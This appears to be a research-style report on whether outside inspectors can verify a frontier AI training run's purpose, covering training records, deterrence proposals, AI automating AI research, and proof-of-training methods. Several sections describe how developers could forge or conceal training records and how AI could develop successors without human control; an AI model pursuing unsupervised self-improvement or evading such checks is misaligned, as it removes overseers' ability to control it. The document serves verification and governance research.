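# Can inspection verify the purpose of a frontier AI training run?

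## What a training run consists of and what inspectors would look for

A training run is the computation that turns code and data into the weights of an AI model, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. A frontier run uses thousands of specialised chips for months. Some proposals for preventing conflict between states competing over AI assume that an outside inspector could examine such a run and determine its purpose. That purpose might be to make a company's next commercial product, or to build a system that would take over AI research and from there reach superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The inspector would have to judge mostly from the files the run leaves behind, plus a few physical measurements such as electric power.

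### One run from start to finish

Most developers of the strongest models sell access to them but keep the details of training private. Even those who release their weights typically withhold the data, code and recipes (Xu, Turki et al., *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). The closest thing to a public account of a frontier run is DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model whose reasoning its Chinese developer placed roughly three to six months behind that of the best closed models. Swiss public institutions publish nearly everything about Apertus, their family of smaller models, including their mistakes, which fills in much of what DeepSeek leaves out.

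The run begins as text. Engineers write the program that will do the training, and a configuration that fixes the model's shape and the schedule of its learning. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of two models, DeepSeek chose 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), of which 49 billion take part in processing any one token, a word or a fragment of a word. This stage leaves a code repository, configuration files and the launch scripts that start the job on the cluster. An expert can work out the scale of the undertaking from them. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations (FLOP) for each active parameter and each token of training data, and DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens:

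$$6 \times (4.9 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

In pre-training, the next stage, the model works through those tokens in batches and learns to predict each next one. After every batch, the program measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts the weights a little. DeepSeek's batches grew to 94.4 million tokens, which implies some 350,000 updates or more, each with a loss value to log. The program also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so that a fault does not wipe out weeks of work. DeepSeek's loss sometimes jumped, so the company built a mechanism that detects a jump, returns the run to a slightly earlier point and continues in a modified mode for a while. The log of an honest run can therefore show training going back to an earlier point.

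During a training run, the chips draw power and exchange data with one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not yet been formally peer reviewed, describes how inspectors could measure the power with meters and intercept the data with network taps. These readings would come from equipment that both sides had vetted, whereas the developer itself keeps all the other records of the run.

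Records of the training data should consist of a list of sources, the scripts that clean and filter them, and the tokenised files that the chips read. The Apertus team had to throw away its first attempt at the smaller model, partly because the corpus was scattered across personal directories with no single manifest. The launch scripts picked up only some of it, and the run went ahead without its high-quality English web text, mathematics and code. Later, an automatic clean-up on the cluster deleted parts of the tokenised corpus, which the team could regenerate from the preparation scripts. Near the end of the larger model's run, some datasets ran out and the mixture drifted from its planned proportions. An inspector who compared the planned mixture with the data the chips processed would have found a discrepancy in both runs. Neither resulted from concealment, so gaps of this kind are weak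 evidence of bad faith.

A training run may also start from an already trained model. Apertus 1.5 started from the finished weights of Apertus 1.0, which had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the smaller model was then trained on about 4 trillion more. The records of the new run therefore cover roughly a fifth of that model's training tokens.

Pre-training produces a model that continues text, and post-training shapes what that model does well. DeepSeek made separate specialists from its pre-trained model for fields including mathematics, coding, instruction following and work as an agent (carrying out a task over many steps with tools). Each specialist first learned to imitate good examples (supervised fine-tuning). It then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored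 well. A set of such tasks with its automatic scoring is called a reinforcement learning environment. For tasks that no simple program can mark, DeepSeek wrote scoring guides and had the model itself grade the attempts. Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to match the predictions of more than ten specialists on text that it had generated itself. DeepSeek held the specialists' weights in central storage during this merging, but an inspector who asked only for the final public model would not come across them.

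Reinforcement learning leaves unusually detailed records, largely for engineering reasons. DeepSeek logs each token as soon as the model produces it, so that work can resume from that point after a chip fails or a more urgent job interrupts it. The model also runs commands inside isolated environments called sandboxes, and one DeepSeek cluster handles hundreds of thousands of them at a time. For each sandbox, the company keeps an ordered log of every command and its result, complete enough to replay the session. An inspector would want these logs, but crash recovery requires them only until the job is done. An inspector who arrives months later may find them gone unless an agreement requires the developer to keep them.

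For a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company used no new post-training algorithm and credits essentially all of the gains to synthetic data and environments. If other developers work the same way, the training code could stay almost the same from one run to the next while the tasks change completely.

Inspectors have no standard list of training stages to check. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, uses scoring guidance that defines a stage as any identifiable step that substantively changes the model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a small open model, lists six major stages, and the developers released a checkpoint from each. Such public disclosures are limited as evidence, though. Under the same scoring guidance, a developer gets credit for releasing training code even if the company uses different code internally.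 That may be a fair way to measure openness, but it is little help to anyone checking a particular run.

Developers test the model during the run. DeepSeek tested the pre-trained model on world knowledge, reasoning, coding, mathematics and long documents, then tested the finished one on agent work as well, with up to 500 steps per task. These tests leave behind scores and the settings used to produce them, which can change the results. DeepSeek's model has three levels of reasoning effort, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which level was used. In the Apertus project, a file conversion silently dropped one setting, which made the converted checkpoints do worse in tests than the originals.

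Use comes last. DeepSeek put its weights online for anyone to download. Other companies run their models on their own servers and charge for access. Any developer can also use a model inside its own organisation (internal deployment), whether or not it releases the model. The developer holds the server logs that record internal deployment. Baker and colleagues warn that looking only at public products would miss large uses that are not public, such as unsafe research and development.

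### Why states would want to know a run's purpose

The interest in purpose comes largely from a theory of deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that built it and lost control of it would endanger them all. They conclude that rivals, whose survival is at stake in either case, will sabotage the project before it finishes. Rivals could covertly tamper with training data or weights, openly launch cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, or, in the extreme, fire missiles at data centers, which are large, easy to find and very expensive to bury. If every state knows this, the argument goes, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured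 destruction of the nuclear age. The route to dominance that worries them most is an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research and development. Critics doubt, among other things, that rivals could observe one another's progress well enough for the threat to be stable.

Anyone who threatens sabotage needs a way to spare harmless targets. *Superintelligence Strategy* addresses this in two short passages. In the first, Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to distinguish destabilising AI projects from acceptable use. A state can use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency from its rivals, including inspections, so that it need not rely on spying alone to decide whether an attack is justified. Data centers that merely serve consumers could then be spared. The paper cites the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent, under which states let unarmed aircraft fly over their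 territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

In the second passage, the inspector is an AI. It would run on site, read the code and the commands that operators give to the machines, and send out a short report or only a verdict. Ideally, outsiders would learn only "whether the facility is creating new destabilizing models". The reason for using an AI is confidentiality, since human inspectors might inadvertently learn trade secrets or classified material and could later leak them. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible" and do not claim that anyone can build such an inspector today.

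The two passages describe tasks of quite different difficulty. An inspector has some hope of distinguishing a data center that only answers customers' questions from one that trains models, because their chips are doing different things. But companies with consumer products also train models, and their next product is itself a new and more capable model. The second passage's conclusion depends on the word "destabilizing", and neither passage includes a test for it.

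*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, singles out the intelligence recursion as the activity worth deterring. It describes this as a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy. It also lists AI-assisted inspections among the measures that could make deterrence more stable. To the complaint that MAIM lacks clear red lines, it answers that deterrence does not need exact ones, since deliberate vagueness can also restrain a rival and governments can clarify their positions as they talk. That answer is reasonable for deterrence but not for inspection, because a machine that must return yes or no has to compare the code and commands with a definite standard.

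In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues consider how the United States might "pace" AI development if the automation of AI research became dangerous, though they are unsure that pacing would do more good than harm. Their preferred version would first set thresholds at which automated research poses severe risks. A developer that crossed one would be given incentives to move resources from the riskiest research towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. As with MAIM, whoever carried out this policy would have to tell one use of the same computers from another. The preparations they recommend include faster work on verification technology, to make agreements possible between parties that do not trust each other.

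### What an inspector could certify

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that must show it complies, either a company or a government answering for the companies on its territory. The verifier is the party that checks, either a government body or a third party. The prover first declares what it has done with its chips, preferably in a form that protects its secrets, and the verifier then tests the declaration. Any penalties come afterwards and are separate from verification. The arrangement has to work even if the prover lies.

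A verifier might have to certify several things about a run, including what the prover ran (the code, data, number of operations and resulting weights) and what the resulting model can do, which requires tests. Baker and colleagues propose a scheme that covers both. The verifier confirms that declared models and outputs were produced as the prover claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. It must also account for all the computing in known data centers and make sure that no large hidden ones exist. They think states could eventually do this in several largely independent ways, ranging from security features inside the chips to whistleblowers and interviews with staff, although many of the technical tools do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

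Their scheme has no separate place for a model's purpose. It applies to rules stated as measurable properties of models, data and code, such as a limit on the number of operations or a maximum score on a test of dangerous ability. They say that whether such a rule serves its political aim is a separate question that needs its own analysis. Purpose could enter only through a measurable feature that goes with one purpose and not another. A specialized coding model like DeepSeek's could be equally useful to paying programmers and to a laboratory that wants to automate its own research. The question is therefore whether an inspector would see any difference in a run's code, logs, data, environments and checkpoints, or in the model's later use and the staff's plans, if the developer meant the model to automate AI research rather than to be sold.

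## Why purpose is harder to verify than capability or activity

A rule about AI training could concern intent, activity, capability or use, and an inspector would need different evidence for each. Intent is what the people in charge mean to do with the model. Activity is what happens on the chips during the run, including how many operations they perform, on which data, and with how much reinforcement learning. Capability is what the finished model can do, which a tester can measure without knowing why anyone built it. Use is the work that people or other programs later give the model. Suppose a company trains a model to write software for customers, and a month after the release it decides to use thousands of copies for its own research. That decision changes the company's intent and its use of the model, but not the records of the run or the model's abilities.

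Verification proposals for AI mostly deal with activity and capability. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a chip-monitoring system that would let governments enforce rules on large training runs. Among other things, a verifier could learn the total amount of computation, features of the training data (such as whether it contains code that exploits security flaws), the fraction of training steps that use reinforcement learning, and the model's test scores. A rule could combine these, for example by requiring a model that has had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code to stay below a certain score.

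Shavit is much less hopeful about telling good purposes from bad ones. He sees no easily observable difference between training a model for social benefit and training one for crime, because both need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. The difference is probably even smaller between training a model to sell as a coding tool and training one to automate a company's own research, because the same model could do both.

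Intent is also hard to establish inside an organisation. Researchers, executives, investors and a government may want different things from the same model, or may not have decided yet. Developers do sometimes sort their runs by intended use, so their records may well label a run's purpose. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September account of how its researchers use AI, describes a pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models "intended for deployment" after a security incident. But the developer writes any such label itself, and it can also use a model labelled for deployment in its own work.

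### What arms inspectors measured

Arms control has long had to deal with equipment and materials that have both peaceful and military uses. Uranium enrichment is the usual comparison. Most power reactors need uranium with about 3–5% of its atoms in the isotope uranium-235, while weapons designers want about 90%. Shavit notes that the same types of centrifuge can produce both, if operators run them for longer and in a different configuration. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. They measure the material, compare it with the operator's accounts and look for anything missing or enriched beyond the declared level. Inspectors could not learn from these checks that a government was planning a bomb if all its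 material was still where it should be. The system aims to detect when a government acts on such a plan, early enough for other states to respond.

Shavit takes this history as a reason to think that a system for distinguishing safe from dangerous training is possible. The history is a good precedent for the institutions such a system would need, but a weaker one for the measurements. A laboratory can measure the proportion of uranium-235 in a sample, and that proportion bears directly on whether the material would work in a bomb. There is no known equivalent measurement for model weights.

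The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose. It treats toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds them in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Inspectors can check the types and quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and also a precursor of mustard gas. A modest stock is easy to explain at an ink manufacturer, but a huge stock has no obvious explanation in a country without an industry that needs it.

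This works because the amount of a chemical needed for legitimate uses can be roughly estimated. The commercial need for computing has no comparable limit. A company that wants to sell the best coding assistant has good reason to do the largest training run it can afford, so the size of the run reveals little about whether it has another purpose.

A treaty can also define what it bans by purpose without having inspections to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention allows biological agents for peaceful purposes and bans them otherwise, but it has gone decades without a working verification system. The Help Net Security article *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* attributes this to the number of parties involved, the spread of research skills, and technology that has both civilian and military uses. At least the last two problems also apply to AI.

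Inspectors would ideally have a physical measurement that distinguishes what is banned from what is allowed, as they did under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security recounts that inspectors used radiation detectors to tell the missiles apart by their neutron signatures. These differed because an SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 carried one. The readings did not reveal what Soviet commanders planned to do with either missile, but inspectors did not need to know this because the treaty banned a type of missile.

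Help Net Security concludes that AI has no signal comparable to the neutron reading, because weights and code show no outward sign of how a model will behave, and it suggests starting by monitoring computing power. It discusses whether a military model will follow orders, which is a question about capability and behaviour. Purpose is even harder to verify. A comparable signal of purpose would have to be a feature that a bid for superintelligence requires and an ordinary AI business does not need. Inspectors would also have to be able to measure it without relying on the developer's word.

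Computing power can't distinguish a run meant to automate AI research from a commercial one, because both need it. A high score on tests of AI research is a better indicator, since a model meant to automate research has to be good at it. But a good commercial coding model may also score high, so the score, like the missiles' shared first stage, may not distinguish the two. The most promising indicator is the research process itself. In a bid for full automation, AI systems would choose an experiment, run it, judge the result and start the next one without a person making the decisions. A company can sell coding assistants without working this way. But this indicator depends on how an organisation uses its models, often after the run has ended, and inspectors have no instrument that can detect that from outside.

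### One run with two purposes

A single training run can be dual-use. The developer can sell the resulting model as a coding assistant and also use the same weights to build its next model. The run then served both to make a commercial product and to automate AI research, so an inspector who has to pick one purpose will get it wrong even with perfect records.

Building a coding tool to sell and automating AI research overlap as purposes because so much of AI research is software work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them expected AI systems to become good programmers first and then gradually become able to do research by themselves. One company scientist thought that a model "really good at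 coding is almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development). But fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas or judging them, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part. If they are right, a developer trying to automate research might train its model harder on choosing and judging experiments than a seller of coding tools would.

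OpenAI already uses its models in both ways. Customers pay for Codex, its coding assistant, and OpenAI's own researchers use it too. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders. Agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation. OpenAI's November follow-up, its second *Research acceleration* report (2026), gives a median of $2,400 a day.

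OpenAI's agents have begun to contribute ideas as well as labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), a Spanish-language news report on the November figures, describes how OpenAI's researchers divided the credit for two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central, and the models only helped to implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named, so the change is confined to one part of the work, but it means that a commercial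 product has helped to design its commercial successor.

Developers are open about wanting more of this. In September, OpenAI wrote that it aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, and that it is making strong progress towards having one by March 2028. It also said it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI gives benevolent reasons for the project, such as cheaper AI for everyone and faster research on AI safety, but it admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve their successors, which then do the same. By November,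 it was warning that its reports on the subject "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI".

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has told prospective investors something similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing for its stock market listing as a plan to "close the loop" of AI improving AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. This is one commentator's summary of a very long legal document. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (2026), Anthropic qualified this in a later amendment, saying it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

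Hendrycks and Khoja claim that most frontier companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. Their evidence is two remarks by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who expect AI to help make smarter AI and perhaps to compress a decade of research into a year or a month. The remarks show that both men expect an enormous speed-up, but not that either plans to take people out of the process. A 2026 joint statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published in full, is more cautious. It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warns that society may need the option to buy time.

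Developers' statements about their plans to automate AI research are of limited use to an inspector. If an agreement prohibited any attempt to automate AI research, OpenAI's announced plans would violate it. If the agreement prohibited only research without human control, OpenAI and Anthropic could both cite statements that they do not plan it, but a developer that was lying could make the same statements.

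### When assistance becomes recursion

Which of those agreements states would want depends on where AI-assisted research ends and an intelligence recursion begins. A recursion requires full autonomy, which is clearly absent when researchers use AI to fix bugs and clearly present when AI does all the research without human researchers. Actual laboratories are somewhere between these extremes, and their position is changing.

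Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers on self-improving AI partly by who approves each improvement. A human may review every change ("in the loop"). A program may score the changes automatically while humans audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy ("on the loop"). Or the system may generate, check and apply its own improvements with no human review (a "closed loop"). Nearly all the papers fall into the "on the loop" category. The survey is less informative about the companies that matter most, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because outsiders see only what those companies publish.

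One laboratory can also be at several levels at once. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their estimated success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, although Infobae notes that the company cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. An inspector with all these figures would still need a rule for combining them. A laboratory that has automated 90% of its tasks but has people choose every experiment may be further from recursion than one that has automated half its tasks, including the choice of experiments.

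Human approval can also become a formality. A 2024 consensus statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, proposed that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, reply that approval means nothing if the person does not understand the work. They quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. Anthropic measures how much research its model leads, but this does not show whether the human supervisor understands the output they approve. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question researchers about their own projects without AI help, and to stop the work if nobody responsible can explain it. These audits would make human control more like an activity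 that can be measured, though the auditors would have to be inside the company.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, treats the difference as more than one of degree. It separates weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make better versions of it, from strong recursion, in which the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Weak recursion is common in history. Metalsmiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. The author knows of no case of strong recursion and sees almost no evidence of one at the AI companies. He supports laws to keep humans in control but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, because he thinks the ban would also hold back medicine and AI safety research.

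The distinction between weak and strong recursion helps in deciding what to prohibit, but it does not tell an inspector when one has become the other, and a recent case suggests that this will be contentious. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic in 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that the company's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the findings that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's filing, as UA.News describes it, said that the company had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold and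 was still evaluating the data. Hyperdimensional objects that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and that people were probably doing most of the specifying. METR had more access than a rival state is ever likely to get, yet its estimate covered a wide range, and informed readers still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

The researchers in the 2025 interviews expected this kind of difficulty. Field and colleagues asked them about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if crossed. Participants were divided on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. A precise threshold, such as a test score, tends to lose its connection to the danger it is supposed to represent. One forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the feared intelligence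 explosion. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and one company scientist expected it to be "a nightmare". Timing was also a problem, since a line that comes too early could block useful work and one that comes too late would be useless.

Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reporting on research automation and more visibility into how companies use models internally. Only five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, so this was not a general rejection of red lines. The interviews can't show what researchers in general believe, because Field and colleagues did not select participants at random and only 25 of the 182 researchers they invited accepted. The number of participants who were worried about automated AI research also depends on how their answers are read. According to the paper's abstract, 20 of the 25 named it among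 the most severe and urgent AI risks, but Bodkin and colleagues count 14 from a chart in the same paper.

Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vague red lines by pointing out that the law constrains people even though courts apply terms such as "reasonable". A human inspectorate could work similarly, by judging each laboratory as a whole. But courts can use vague standards because a judge has the authority to settle disputes about them. Rival states have no such judge, and each would suspect the other of interpreting the standard to suit itself.

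### How much a piece of evidence should count

Few of the things an inspector finds will settle the question of purpose, but some should change an inspector's mind much more than others. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

$$\frac{P(\text{bid}\mid E)}{P(\text{commercial}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{bid})}{P(\text{commercial})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{bid})}{P(E\mid\text{commercial})}$$

Here a bid is a run whose developer means the model to take over AI research without human control, even if the developer will also sell the model. Any other run is commercial. *E* is the evidence, such as an unusually large share of programming tasks in the training. The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the run is a bid once the inspector has seen the evidence. They equal the prior odds, from before the inspector saw it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence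 appears in bids divided by how often it appears in commercial runs.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of large runs are bids, so that 1,000 runs include 50 bids and 950 commercial runs. If a feature appears in 90% of bids and 60% of commercial runs, an inspector will find it in 45 bids and 570 commercial runs. Only about 7% of the runs with the feature are bids, hardly more than the 5% among all runs. If the feature appears in only 5% of commercial runs, the inspector will find it in the same 45 bids but in only about 48 commercial runs, so about 49% of the runs with the feature are bids.

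| Bids with the feature | Commercial runs with it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a bid if present | Probability of a bid if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 49% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 2 | 10% | 4.7% |

A feature that is equally common in both kinds of run is not evidence of a run's purpose, however alarming it looks. Dual use makes purpose hard to verify because, if a developer would carry out exactly the same run for either purpose, every genuine record of that run has a likelihood ratio of one.

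The last row shows the effect of concealment. Shavit assumes that the party under inspection will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply. Suppose such developers learn to hide the strong feature from the second row, so that it shows up in only 10% of bids. Finding it then raises the probability to just 10%, and not finding it is no longer reassuring, because the probability stays close to the original 5%. A feature is therefore much more informative if a developer cannot hide it without giving up the project, as with the warheads on the SS-20.

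Inspectors could try to make up for weak evidence by collecting a lot of it. From the same 5% starting point, they would need eight independent features, each with a ratio of 1.5, to push the probability above one half. But the features usually would not be independent. A developer that wants a strong coding model will collect more code, build more programming tasks and get higher programming scores. All three follow from a single decision, so multiplying their ratios would count that decision three times.

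Even a 49% probability is a poor basis for sabotage, because about half of the projects attacked would be commercial. To reach 95% from the same starting point, an inspector would need a likelihood ratio of 361, which means that a feature present in 90% of bids would have to appear in only about one in 400 commercial runs.

Governments will also disagree about the prior. A government with a prior of 30% would move to about 89% on seeing the strong feature, while one with a prior of 5% would move to 49%. Inspectors cannot settle that disagreement, but they might agree on the likelihood ratio. With no record of confirmed bids to count, they would have to estimate it by working out what a developer would do differently if it wanted a model to take over its research.

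## Confirming that the records shown belong to the actual run

A likelihood ratio based on a run's records is reliable only if the records are accurate. Finding few programming tasks in a declared dataset, for example, is worthless if the developer trained on something else. The verifier therefore first has to establish that the declared code and data produced the model in question, and that no large run is missing from the records. Both are hard to establish because the developer keeps almost all the records itself, and a developer that is breaking the rules has a reason to edit them.

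### Rerunning parts of the training

The main technique began as a way to settle ownership disputes. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted a company to be able to prove that it had trained a model that someone else had stolen. Their method relies on the fact that training proceeds in small steps that anyone with the right information can repeat. At each step the program moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss on a batch of data:

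$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(W_{i-1})$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the weights before and after the step, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a slight change in each weight, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The prover logs which data went into each batch and saves checkpoints during training. The verifier then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one and compares the result with the later one. A thief who has only the final weights would have to fabricate a training record that ends at them. Jia and colleagues argue that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computing as honest training.

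That is enough to deter a thief, who gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than the model. A government hiding a research programme might be willing to pay more. It would also find forgery easier, because it did train the model and can adapt the genuine records. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore set a stricter standard called proof of training data. The verifier should almost always accept a true account of the training data and almost always reject a false one, even if the forger can spend more on computing than the original run cost. They do not claim to have met this standard and present their tests as an opening proposal.

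Their procedure starts before training. The prover puts each item of data through a hash function, which turns it into a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the item. It then combines these strings with a random number of its own to make a seed:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ \dots \circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

$H$ is the hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the items of data, and $\circ$ means joining strings end to end. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the training data. If the prover later swaps in a more innocent dataset, even one that differs by a single bit, the seed changes and the new data order does not match the saved checkpoints.

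The prover then trains the model, saves a checkpoint at the end of each segment of the run, and hands over the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier confirms that the seed gives the declared starting weights and runs some low-compute tests on every segment. One measures how far the weights moved, since an unusually large jump is suspicious. Another checks for memorisation. A model predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues, so each checkpoint should show the strongest memorisation of the data the prover says came immediately before it.

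Finally, the verifier reruns any suspicious segments along with a random selection of others. If $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the declared checkpoints at either end of a segment and $\hat{W}_i$ is the result of the rerun, the segment passes when

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i\rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\right)} < \epsilon$$

The numerator is the distance between the declared result and the rerun's result. The denominator is the average distance the weights moved during the segment, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance the verifier allows for hardware noise.

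A run that starts from an existing model, as Apertus 1.5 did, has no random starting weights to check. Jia and colleagues allow such a start if the earlier model has its own valid proof. An inspector would then need an unbroken chain of proofs back to a random start, which a developer could not supply without having kept the older records.

### Results on small models

Choi and colleagues tested their procedure mainly on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 segments. They also examined three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, because the research group EleutherAI had published the exact order of their training data.

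When parts of two different runs were joined to make a false record, the weights jumped at the join and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data. Invented checkpoints gave a smooth loss curve but failed the memorisation test, even when the test used only 1% of the data. The same test could distinguish honest segments from segments in which training had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

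Secret additions were harder to find. The memorisation test missed them because a verifier cannot test for text it does not know about. But the weights had moved unusually far in the segments with added data, and a rerun exposed the difference. This worked when Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to a segment and when they added only 5% of computer code. This is the most important kind of forgery to catch when judging purpose, because a developer hiding an interest in automated research would leave the relevant tasks out of its declared data.

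The new tests needed only 1.3% as much computing as the training run. For each segment, the verifier computes the loss on the equivalent of four samples, each containing 1% as much data as the segment, and computing a loss takes about a third of the work of training on the same data:

$$4 \times 1\% \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$$

The reruns cost extra.

These models were tiny by current standards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 13,000 times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2, and its pre-training took roughly 1.5 million times as much computing. There is some reason to expect the memorisation test to work at larger scales, because the effect was stronger in the larger models that Choi and colleagues examined. But the effect was weaker near the end of training, when updates to the model become smaller.

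A more serious limit is that the seed requires the dataset to exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data as it goes, so the protocol does not cover this stage, which DeepSeek credits with essentially all the gains of its later model. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could check whether the prover had generated the data in a way that would help it forge records, but nobody has shown that this would be enough. DeepSeek's practice of logging every token might help, because a verifier could in principle rerun the model on a sample of tasks to check its logged attempts, and separately rerun the weight updates that followed.

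### How many segments to rerun

If a fraction $f$ of the segments is false and the verifier reruns $n$ segments at random, the probability of catching at least one false segment is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With 300 reruns, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a prover that falsified 1% of the segments. If the prover falsified only 0.1%, the chance drops to 26%, and the verifier would need about 3,000 reruns to get it back to 95%. Even 0.1% of a frontier run can still be a lot of training. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it is 33 billion tokens.

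The computation needed for 300 reruns depends on the length of the segments. DeepSeek's pre-training involved about 350,000 updates. If the company saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, as Choi and colleagues did, there would be 350 segments, and rerunning 300 of them would repeat 86% of the training computation. A checkpoint every 100 updates would give 3,500 segments and reduce the share to 9%, but the prover would have to store about 11 petabytes of weights, at two bytes per parameter, plus the extra data needed to resume training. To reduce storage, Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier pick a long segment and the prover rerun it on its own machines, saving more frequent checkpoints. The verifier then checks a few of the resulting shorter segments.

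Random sampling is a poor way to find a single false join between two runs. If one segment in 3,500 is false, a verifier who reruns 300 at random has only a 9% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running tests that take little compute on every segment.

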